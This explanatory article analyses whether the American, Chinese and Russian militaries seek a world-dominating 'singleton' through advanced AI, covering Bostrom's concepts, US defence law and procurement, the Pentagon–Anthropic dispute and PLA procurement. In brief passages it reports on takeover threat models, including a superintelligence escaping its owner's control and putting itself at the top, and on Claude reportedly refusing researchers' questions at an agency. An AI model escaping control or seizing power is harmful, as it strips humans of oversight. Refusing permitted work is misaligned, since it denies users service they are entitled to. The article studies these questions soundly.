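# Military pursuit of advanced AI and the risk of a world-dominating system controlled by one state

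## The claim, its terms and its premises

Most large armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks such as sorting satellite images, planning supply runs or drafting paperwork. A much bigger claim is that the militaries of the United States, China and Russia want advanced AI to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, and that whichever state got it first could turn its lead into permanent control of the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this end state its usual name, a "singleton".

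Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than people would also be better at designing even more intelligent machines. Pimpale attributes much of the idea's current reach in American policy circles to Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted that the United States and China would race each other once both understood what exclusive control of such machines would bring.

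*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) calls this family of views the "dominance doctrine" and compares it with two rivals. Adherents of the "extinction doctrine" expect humanity to lose control of superintelligent machines, while adherents of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work but leave the international order roughly as it is. All three doctrines are forecasts about a technology, and the popular version of the claim tends not to distinguish such forecasts from what militaries are actually buying.

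### Singleton and decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, borrowed the set-theory term for a set with one member to describe a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. An empire that still faces a threat from a neighbour or a coup is therefore not a singleton.

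The definition covers more than machines, states and tyrants. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine so discreet that people hardly notice it, and a moral code that so many people follow and enforce that nobody gains by staying outside it. He argued that all of these could solve global coordination problems such as arms races. He thought it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, and he thought a good one might be worth having.

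Bostrom worried about a bad singleton. A badly governed country today can be overtaken by its competitors, lose people to emigration, or learn from a better-run neighbour, but a singleton would have no competitors or neighbours. He also thought a singleton might last for ever if surveillance, "mind control" and other security technologies became good enough to stop challengers from emerging within it. The military claim concerns only a singleton that serves an existing state and grows out of that state's technological lead.

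The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from Bostrom's later book, *Superintelligence* (2014). It means a lead in technology and other means large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. A state with such an advantage could form a singleton but might choose not to. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, adds that the advantage is relative to its time, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also says that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, coined "major strategic advantage" for a smaller lead that is still sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. A state whose arsenal could kill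 hundreds of millions of people would have a major strategic advantage, but it might still be unable to govern a single foreign city.

Pimpale finds Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage too loose to apply and offers a tighter one. An actor has such an advantage if it has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own, while it continues developing. Pimpale includes will because a method that an actor would never use hardly counts. For example, a plague that killed 99% of humanity might suit a terrorist group, but no democracy would consider it. Including will is sensible for comparing weapons but less helpful for judging the claim about states, because whether a state could dominate the world and whether it would are different questions with different evidence. Bostrom separated these questions, and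 the term is clearer when it covers only ability.

Three more familiar conditions are easy to confuse with these. One is military superiority, the ability to beat a rival in war. The United States had an extreme form of it from 1945 to 1949, when it alone had atomic bombs. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who at times favoured a preventive nuclear war against the Soviet Union. The United States did not attack, the Soviets built their own bomb, and no singleton emerged. Superiority is worth even less once the weaker side has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike.

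Hegemony is leadership among states that remain independent. After the Soviet collapse in 1991, the United States had the world's strongest armed forces and a worldwide network of allies, but it could not keep North Korea from testing a nuclear device in 2006. World government means common institutions with authority over every country. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have given an international agency such authority over atomic weapons alone, with penalties that no great power could veto. Bostrom counts ordinary world government as one of many types of singleton, though a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach.

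### AGI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. This definition roughly follows *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), but other writers set the bar elsewhere. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard and scores AI systems from 0% to 100% on tests that psychologists use on people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects that definition and several others, partly on the ground that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. Rendall and colleagues mention that some people think AGI has already arrived. A minister's promise that his country will reach AGI first could therefore refer to the product of a vast research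 programme or to next year's commercial chatbot. "Frontier model", which means one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, is a more modest term and often a more useful one.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues say it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice, but describe it as still only a theoretical possibility. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* reports that since September 2026 the US executive branch has used "Super Intelligence" for everything that US law calls artificial intelligence, so the phrase in its documents does not indicate how capable a system is.

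An intelligence explosion is a self-reinforcing speed-up in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The loop could include chips and chip factories as well as software. It matters to the military claim because people usually cite it as the reason to expect a small lead to become a huge one. In the dominance doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues describe it, the first actor to automate AI research could extend even a slight lead until nobody could catch up. Pimpale is more cautious, arguing that systems of the present kind need long training, so reaching superintelligence would take months or years. On this view, several projects might get there in parallel without any of them gaining a massive lead.

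### Four premises and a consequence

The claim sounds like one prediction, but it joins four statements:

1. The armed forces of the United States, China and Russia seek a decisive advantage through advanced AI.
2. Advanced AI could give one state such an advantage.
3. The state that held the advantage would turn it into lasting rule over the others.
4. The AI system would remain in that state's service.

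Someone who gave each of these four premises an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would put the whole claim at about 41%. At 50% each, the figure drops to about 6%. These percentages are invented and the real ones are unknown, but a claim that requires several plausible premises to all be true can still be unlikely.

Documents could settle only the statement about what armed forces seek, because it alone concerns the present. The other three concern a technology nobody has yet built, and experts divide over them into the camps that Amadori and colleagues describe. Adherents of the replacement doctrine deny that AI could lift one state above all the rest. Adherents of the extinction doctrine accept that AI could give such power but deny that anyone would keep it. Even in the dominance camp, some imagine a coalition of democracies that would use its lead to press other countries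 into a non-proliferation agreement, which would fall well short of ruling them.

The premises also differ in how much the danger would shrink if they were false. If no military is trying to build AGI, a company might still build it, and a government could then take it over. Amadori and colleagues count Meta and Alibaba among the firms that explicitly aim at superintelligence. If the system escaped its owner's control, other countries would be no safer. Rendall and colleagues argue that a state with a decisive advantage could replace the anarchy of international relations with a hierarchy, and that a superintelligence beyond human control might put itself at the top instead.

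Rivals who believe these premises have reason to act early, even if the premises are false and superintelligence is impossible. For example, a government might spend heavily on AI for hospitals and ports. If a neighbouring government believes that the first state to reach superintelligence will rule the world, and cannot check what the money is for, it may speed up its own programme, prepare sabotage or consider a preventive attack, which is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. International relations scholars call this pattern a security dilemma, in which what one state does for its own safety makes others less safe, so they respond in kind.

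The scenario requires governments to take the prospect of superintelligence seriously, and they may not. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they lack concrete evidence of it, which would reduce the danger of preventive war.

### Grades of aim and kinds of evidence

"Seek" can describe three quite different aims that armed forces have for AI. Adoption means simply using AI. Pursuit of superiority means using it to outmatch rivals. Pursuit of decisive advantage means building AGI or superintelligence to dominate them.

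If an army bought 40,000 chatbot licences so that its staff officers could summarise reports faster, the contract would be excellent evidence of adoption but poor evidence that the army hoped to outmatch anyone, since tax offices and insurers buy the same product for the same reason. Stronger evidence of that aim would be a written requirement that brigades plan faster than a named opponent, along with exercises to test whether they do. Even this would not show an attempt to build AGI, let alone to rule anybody with it. The same would be true if the chatbot's maker hoped to create superintelligence, because that ambition would still be the company's, even though the army's money helped to fund it.

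Real evidence varies in quality as well as in what it is evidence of. A reasonable way to weigh it is by how much it costs a government to produce and how hard it would be to take back. That gives the following order, strongest first:

1. Law and budget. A legislature has voted, and officials have to comply or spend. A statute is evidence only of what it orders, however grand its title.
2. Procurement. Money has changed hands for a particular product. The buyer's purpose is often a matter of guesswork.
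3. Official doctrine, meaning the manuals and strategies that a command has approved. From these one can learn how a force expects to fight, sometimes years before it has the equipment.
4. Leaders' speeches. A president addresses voters, investors, allies and enemies all at once, and can drop the theme the following week.
5. Officers' essays in military journals. They are a good guide to what a profession is debating, but an author may be pressing for something because his superiors have not accepted it.
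6. Outside inference by scholars, journalists and think tanks, who reason from incentives or from fragments.

A piece of evidence can rank low and still support a high grade of aim, or the reverse. In 2024, for example, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" for acquiring AGI. Rendall and colleagues cite the recommendation among the signs that a race narrative has taken hold, and such a programme could well amount to a pursuit of decisive advantage. But the recommendation was only advice and did not require the armed forces to act.

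In December 2025 Congress legislated on AGI in the annual defence act for fiscal year 2026. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), is the strongest kind of evidence. It orders the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee of senior officials, which must write policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", study whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, and report by 31 January 2027. The section does not define AGI or order anyone to build it. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act and find that many aim to speed up adoption, the lowest of the three grades.

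The ranking is biased because governments differ in how much they publish. The United States publishes its defence laws and a good part of its military budget. China and Russia publish much less, so evidence about them comes more often from speeches, essays and outside inference. A difference in openness can therefore be mistaken for a difference in intent. A lack of published evidence is also hard to interpret, because a government building a system to dominate its rivals would have a strong motive to keep it out of its published budget.

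## What the United States military seeks and builds

Outsiders can judge much of the United States' military AI from published statutes, budget requests, a policy memorandum, contracts, court rulings and many speeches. These documents use two names for the same institution because President Trump made "Department of War" a second title for the Department of Defense in September 2025. Only Congress can change the formal name.

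### Congress and AGI

Section 1535, the AGI provision of the U.S. fiscal 2026 defence act, calls for an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of very senior officials to be in place by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair it. The other members include the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps, Space Force and National Guard Bureau, four under secretaries and the head of the Pentagon's AI office.

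The committee must forecast which technologies might lead to AGI, from today's frontier models to chips that imitate the brain. It must also assess how general-purpose AI would affect commanders in the field, propose limits that ensure humans can override it, and prepare defences against adversaries who use it. A military would want to know all of this if it were cautious about buying AI or worried about defending against it.

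Congress gave the committee no staff or money of its own and required it to meet only once every three months. Basumallik and colleagues estimate that it might meet only three or four times before its report is due in January 2027, and they worry that its busy members will delegate the work to people with less authority. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a staff briefing on the plans. As of 30 June, no public document showed whether the committee existed or had met. The Pentagon did not have to announce either, so the lack of a public record does not prove that it ignored the law. Still, an unfunded committee that meets four times a year would be poorly suited to building AGI quickly. The deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part of the report, which should make the committee's work easier to judge.

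In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had recommended to Congress a much bolder "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. It also called for multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the highest priority rating in defence purchasing for AI equipment. Congress did not take up the AGI programme in the fiscal 2026 act, and it is not among the act's major AI provisions compiled by Basumallik and colleagues. The White House compared its Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025, to the Manhattan Project, but the mission is an Energy Department effort to speed up scientific research with AI.

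In June 2026, Harrigan, a Republican congressman from North Carolina, proposed a more cautious version of the idea. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) would add an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" to the defence bill for fiscal 2027. He wanted the Pentagon's AI office to run war games about AGI, track China's progress towards it, and plan how to keep dangerous systems from spreading, perhaps by borrowing from the rules that protect nuclear secrets. Unlike section 1535, the amendment defines AGI. Its definition is AI that matches or exceeds human experts across many domains, including cyber attack, persuasion and self-improvement.

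One clause of Harrigan's amendment would have had the office assess the value of a "centralized, highly secure, Department-led project" to develop AGI, including its chain of command, location, staffing and defences against Chinese espionage. Such a project would come close to the pursuit of decisive advantage, though Harrigan asked only for a study of whether to start one. The amendment was filed with the Rules Committee, which decides what the House may vote on. Filing gave it no legal force, and it is unclear whether it ever got a vote.

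### The January 2026 memorandum

The main policy document is Department of War (2026), a six-page memorandum of 9 January in which Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force and to accelerate "America's Military AI Dominance". Hegseth used "dominance" for a more ordinary aim than the word might suggest. He wrote that the United States already led its adversaries in integrating AI into its forces and had to stay ahead in a race that would last "for the foreseeable future". Someone who expected the first state with superintelligence to win permanently would be unlikely to describe the race as having no foreseeable end.

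Hegseth named seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single accountable leader who had to report progress every month and put something in front of real users within six months. Five are about fighting or intelligence:

- Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to try out ways of fighting with and against AI.
- Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, for work from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", meaning the steps from finding a target to striking it.
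- Ender's Foundry builds faster simulations, so that American forces stay ahead of opponents who use AI.
- Open Arsenal is supposed to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".
- Project Grant is about deterrence, which Hegseth wanted to move from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure". The memorandum does not explain how.

These five fit the pursuit of superiority. The remaining two, GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents, are adoption projects that bring AI models and agents into the department's everyday work. None of the seven is a project to train a frontier model, and neither AGI nor superintelligence appears in the unclassified text. The memorandum also has a classified annex of special initiatives, which outsiders cannot assess.

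Hegseth wanted the military to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and he created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that could waive any requirement not set by statute. Exercises that made no meaningful use of AI or autonomy would have their funding reviewed. He also told the department to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks of AI systems that do not fully do what their users or makers intend.

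Congress had set a much slower timetable for checking the same products. According to Basumallik and colleagues, section 1533 of the defence act gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to finish a standard method for assessing AI models and until January 2028 to use it on its major systems. A model that arrived under the 30-day rule in early 2026 could be nearly two years old by the second deadline.

Much of what the Pentagon has done since then is adopt AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano (2026) report that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, thought the department had long underused AI. They also mention plans to put commercial models such as Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, on both classified and unclassified networks. The department opened GenAI.mil in December 2025, and Hegseth intended it for all three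 million civilian and military personnel. CDAO (2026), a notice from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, announced that GAMECHANGER, an application for searching policy documents, would move to GenAI.mil on 26 June, a change that a large insurer might also make to its staff software.

Palantir built the Maven Smart System to combine intelligence from many sources and help commanders follow and direct a battle. The Pentagon treats it as its flagship AI platform for command. In 2026 the department's leaders ordered staff to turn it into a formal programme of record, which gives a system a settled place in the budget. This procurement supports the pursuit of superiority, because the system is meant to help commanders understand a battle and act on it faster than the enemy can.

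### An Autonomous Warfare Command

The biggest sums the Pentagon has requested are for drones. Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026) puts all the drone and counter-drone lines in the fiscal 2027 request at nearly $74 billion, which Pentagon officials have called the largest investment in such technologies in American history. One small organisation, DAWG, had previously received about $226 million. According to UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*, the Pentagon planned to spend nearly $55 billion on it, roughly 240 times as much. Congress had not approved the budget as of mid-October 2026, so the planned sums show only what the Pentagon wants to spend.

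The plans for a headquarters also grew. Hegseth first spoke of a sub-unified command within one of the eleven combatant commands that run American military operations. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth proposed a full command on 30 September in a speech at the Marine Corps base in Quantico.

*Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* (Ryan) describes the two-page founding memorandum. A four-star officer would lead the command, which would have its own people, budget, purchasing powers and career paths. It would support regional commands such as those for the Pacific and the Middle East. Project Agincourt, an office under Owen West, would prepare for the command's creation, and the Pentagon would work with Congress on a law to establish the command by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm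 up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the project's leaders set these deadlines exactly two months after the Quantico speech.

Ryan points out that Ukraine and Russia had already formed drone organisations. The American plan looks like an attempt to catch up with what those two armies learned in battle and then pull ahead. This is a pursuit of superiority, and probably the most expensive American one. An autonomous drone can navigate or find a target without constant steering by a pilot, which doesn't require anything like AGI.

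### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. Cameron Stanley, who runs it, said its mission was to use "sovereign Super Intelligence to ensure decisive military superiority across every domain" (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). A reader without the background might well conclude that the American military had superintelligence and was about to use it on everyone else.

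In September, Trump ordered executive branch agencies to replace "AI" with "SI" in official letters, websites, reports and job titles. The Marine Corps passed the instruction on in October. Under its guidance, the rules on security, privacy, purchasing and responsible use stayed the same, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*.

The office got a new logo, web address and social media accounts, while its programmes, calls for bids and partnerships continued. It still supports Maven and the War Data Platform, for which the department gave Accenture an $821 million order in July, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. A more important change had come in August 2025, when Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed the office under the research and engineering chief to speed up adoption, according to the Congressional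 Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025).

The public lost some information around the time of the renaming. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's website now named only two officials, Stanley and his deputy, though earlier versions had listed more. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running Maven. A former military official told her that without openness there was a real risk of people misusing or misapplying AI. Having less public information makes the American programme harder to judge from outside, but leaving names off a website is weak evidence of any particular aim.

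Trump used the term again on 4 October, when he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force of four officials. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members are Michael from the Pentagon, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the group will consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. Engadget's *Trump announces an AI czar for his newly created 'Super Intelligence Force'* says its first task is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days. Trump did not say what powers it would have.

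Clayton did argue for staying ahead in the race. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*. He added that falling behind would increase the danger from adversaries. He made this argument in a newspaper interview, which commits the government to very little.

### Officials, officers and executives

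Several of the people in charge came from business. Stanley, an Air Force veteran, ran Project Maven, the Pentagon's early effort to apply AI to military intelligence. He then worked for Amazon's cloud division and took over the AI office in January 2026. According to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, Michael was Uber's chief business officer until 2017, and Kupor was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth praises the private-sector recruits on Stanley's team and hopes they will attract more.

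People have also moved between the military and technology companies. Paul Nakasone, a retired Army general who had led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. A year later, the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its Reserve to advise it part-time: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI.

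The effects of this movement of people between industry and the Pentagon can only be inferred. Defence companies have hired retired generals for generations, and a department that buys most of its software needs people who know the sellers. More worryingly, recruits from companies that hope to build AGI could bring that hope to the Pentagon, along with the belief that whoever builds it first wins. But a part-time lieutenant colonel does not set national strategy, and the policies these officials have issued are mostly about using commercial products sooner.

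Ben Zweibelson, a retired Army officer, published "The Singleton Paradox" in Marine Corps University's *Journal of Advanced Military Studies* in 2023. He uses "singleton" for a future AI that takes over central decision-making for whole organisations or even societies, which is narrower than Bostrom's definition. His paradox is that such a machine might end war or instead set off a catastrophic one between those who have a singleton and those still trying to build one. The essay is good evidence that the concept has reached American military readers, but it is one author's commentary, not doctrine. The possibility of such a war is also as much a reason to fear the race to build a singleton as a reason to join it.

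### The dispute with Anthropic

Private companies build the frontier models that the American military uses. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, describes contracts that four AI companies signed with the Pentagon in July 2025, worth up to $200 million each and at most $800 million in total. In his memorandum, Hegseth counted on "hundreds of billions" of private investment in American AI. The Pentagon is therefore an important but fairly small customer, and the companies can turn it down.

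Anthropic had placed its Claude models on classified government networks by 2024. In talks in early 2026, the Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, in line with Hegseth's order to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract within 180 days. Anthropic asked for exceptions for fully autonomous weapons, because it thought current models were too unreliable, and for mass surveillance of Americans, which it regarded as a violation of fundamental rights.

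The talks failed. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk. He formally applied the label on 3 March under two laws. It allowed the Pentagon to bar Anthropic's products from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. In June the Commerce Department reportedly put export controls on two of Anthropic's newest models and lifted them 18 days later.

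Anthropic sued over both designations and won one case. In August, Judge Rita Lin in northern California found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public statements.

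The company lost the other case in Washington on 25 September. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) describes the decision as a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. The judges split two to one, partly over motive. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority required only a reasonable judgement of risk, not a finding that the company meant harm. The dissenting judge thought the law required malice. The government had shown that Claude once refused to answer researchers' questions at an agency, and that Anthropic had said one possible operation would break its terms of use. Officials feared that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during a battle.

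The majority also relied on Anthropic's technical control over its product. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The judges found it sufficient that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. On its own, that reason would apply to any company that trains and updates a model for the Pentagon. To avoid the problem entirely, a military would have to train its own model.

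Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines and Jake Sullivan, asked the full court to reconsider. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argued that Hegseth had announced his conclusion first and found reasons for it later, and warned that the decision could discourage AI companies from setting safety limits and cut the government off from useful models. On 18 November the Trump administration opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the exclusion still in force, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant one, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

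On the same day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk, in an interview that Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces. He complained that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader ban than the two exceptions Anthropic had described. Asked whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he said it did not for "war activities". The article also cites a CNBC report that the military had used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

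The government was able to stop buying from Anthropic, put pressure on contractors who used its products and briefly restrict its exports, but in nine months it did not get the company to accept the disputed uses. Competition from other suppliers was probably its most effective source of pressure. By 1 May xAI, Google and six other technology companies had agreed to supply AI for classified systems, and in June Trump ordered defence and intelligence agencies to speed up the purchase of the most advanced models from several vendors. The government also has stronger tools, such as the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets it put its orders ahead of those of a company's other customers. A president determined to get AGI for the military might try to extend that law to a whole laboratory, and the courts would have to decide whether the law allowed it.

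### The grade the evidence supports

The public evidence suggests that the United States military is pursuing superiority in AI, and that much of its activity is ordinary adoption. One of the better reasons not to infer a plan for world domination is Hegseth's target of giving his forces new models within 30 days of their public release. A state with such a plan would want the best models before anyone else had them and would try to keep them off the market. The June export controls on Anthropic's models were a small step in that direction, but they lasted less than three weeks.

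The fight over contract terms also suggests that the military wants to use whatever technology American companies make to fight better than its rivals. The Pentagon demanded freedom to use Anthropic's commercial product for any lawful purpose, including in weapons, but it did not ask for exclusive rights or for control over what the company built next.

Raising the grade would require evidence such as funding for a Pentagon project to develop AGI, or an order giving the military first claim on new models. The closest thing to either in the public record is Harrigan's proposed study, which might have concluded that the project was a bad idea. The classified annex could contain something more ambitious. The United States could also gain a decisive advantage without seeking one. If an American company built superintelligence, the armed forces would, under Hegseth's procurement rules, ask for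 it within 30 days of its release.

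## What the Chinese military seeks and builds

Public information about AI in China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) comes mostly from doctrine, journals, newspapers and thousands of small purchase requests that the PLA once posted online. These sources are fairly detailed about what the PLA wants but show much less about what it has.

### Intelligentized warfare

The PLA expects to fight "intelligentized" wars, in which AI shapes command, weapons and information. The word translates the Chinese *zhinenghua*, the last of three stages of modernisation that China's leader, Xi Jinping, listed in 2020. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, explain how each stage prepares for the next. Mechanization gives the PLA enough modern weapons, and informatization connects them and collects their data. Intelligentization then uses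 AI to manage that data so commanders can decide faster and weapons can do more on their own. Xi wants a "world-class" military by the middle of the century.

The doctrine grew out of an older debate about information technology. *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト* ("The military impact of AI as the PLA sees it"; Iida, 2020) describes a 2013 textbook from the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences. The textbook presents war as consisting of matter, energy and information, and describes mechanised armies as having won by using matter and energy to destroy people and equipment. As AI improved, Chinese strategists began to ask what it would change, and some thought the change could be revolutionary if the technology advanced far enough.

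Intelligentization has had political backing for years. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) reports that Xi mentioned it at the Communist Party's congress in October 2022. In *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization*, Chai and Hsieh (2024), two researchers at a Taiwanese defence institute, thought the PLA might also rewrite its strategic guideline, the top-level instruction on what kind of war to prepare for. The change would replace the current goal of winning informatized wars with that of winning intelligentized ones.

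PLA writers want people and machines to make command decisions together, each covering for the other's weaknesses. Iida reports that they expect unmanned systems to do most of the fighting at the front, while people move back to direct campaigns and set strategy. They also expect the battlefield to spread into the "cognitive domain", meaning the perceptions, beliefs and reasoning of people on the other side.

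In January 2025, two authors from an air defence brigade of the Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan, suggested that headquarters should stop assigning targets to particular weapons in advance. As Wang and colleagues describe the scheme, headquarters would instead post a live list of targets, and software would estimate how much damage each available weapon could do and assign the strikes. The two brigade authors called this "order dispatch", and it resembles the way a ride-hailing app sends each customer the best-placed driver.

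The PLA's theory of victory explains why it cares so much about data. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes two linked concepts. "System destruction warfare" means paralysing an enemy by hitting its sensors, communications and command posts. "Multi-domain precision warfare" means using AI to find those weak points and strike them. A military that cannot see or give orders may stop functioning even if most of its ships and tanks survive, so the approach appeals to a force that expects to face a stronger one.

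Some supporters of China's military AI effort hope the country will surpass other armed forces, not just catch up. Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, wrote in 2025 of creating "a new generational gap" with the armed forces of developed countries, which would put China far ahead of them. Chai and Hsieh doubted that China could soon even catch up with the United States in military AI.

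### The PLA's requests to companies

China's state arms conglomerates have struggled to develop the technology that intelligentization needs. The PLA has therefore turned increasingly to commercial companies under "military-civil fusion", a government strategy for moving technology between the civilian economy and the armed forces. The PLA had to tell those companies what it wanted, which gave researchers written requests to study.

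Probasco and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They searched a larger set of procurement documents for keywords and used a language model to identify which ones concerned AI and translate the documents into English. The researchers checked a large subset of the translations by hand against the Chinese. They concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and left most requests for robots, vehicles, chips and satellites to later papers.

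Some of the requests are startlingly specific:

- a control system for more than 80 aircraft at once, at distances of over 200 miles;
- software to recognise submarines by their sound and to help torpedoes home in on them;
- algorithms to work out a satellite's orbit, so that the PLA can track it more precisely and perhaps target it;
- a deepfake system with a library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages, which could replace the faces of people in videos;
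- a security system with room to store five million faces and five million vehicles;
- a language model to watch the internet for early signs of an outbreak of disease.

The researchers noticed that the requests concentrated on American strengths. Chinese planners worry about American submarines, which are harder to detect than China's and could matter a great deal in a war over Taiwan. Many requests were for ways to detect objects under water, including basic work such as mapping salinity and background noise. Others dealt with satellites, on which American forces depend.

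The PLA also wants AI to help its officers think. Some requests were for systems that gather news, social media and business data and try to predict unrest or political tension abroad, while others were for help choosing targets. Many armed forces are buying such tools, but the PLA has an extra reason to do so because it distrusts its own officers' judgement. It calls their failings the "five incapables", which Wang and colleagues list as trouble with judging a situation, understanding what superiors intend, making independent decisions, deploying forces and coping with surprises.

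Most of the contracts were small, and many gave the supplier only three to six months to deliver. Probasco and colleagues infer that the PLA was trying out prototypes and did not expect all of them to work. They found no requests for major weapons systems. Many requests required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which excluded the youngest companies. The PLA still asked for models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company founded in 2023. It also asked for advanced chips from the American designers NVIDIA and AMD.

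A request for proposals is good evidence of what a buyer wants, but weaker evidence than a signed contract, because the buyer has not yet paid for anything. The CSET researchers could not tell which requests led to a working product or whether any unit used it. They also did not count requests by purpose, because many covered several purposes or gave too little detail. Their work is hard to check because the documents are no longer online and the researchers chose not to cite them individually.

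None of the requests the researchers describe mentions AGI. This is only slight evidence against a Chinese military AGI project, because nobody would buy AGI through a public tender with a six-month deadline, and the researchers had no access to classified documents.

### What Chinese military authors write

Wang and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, studied PLA authors' publications rather than the PLA's procurement. They reviewed more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries from January 2024 to July 2025. The journal articles came from 16 journals. Some belong to PLA institutions, and the others are leading AI or defence-industry journals in which PLA researchers often publish.

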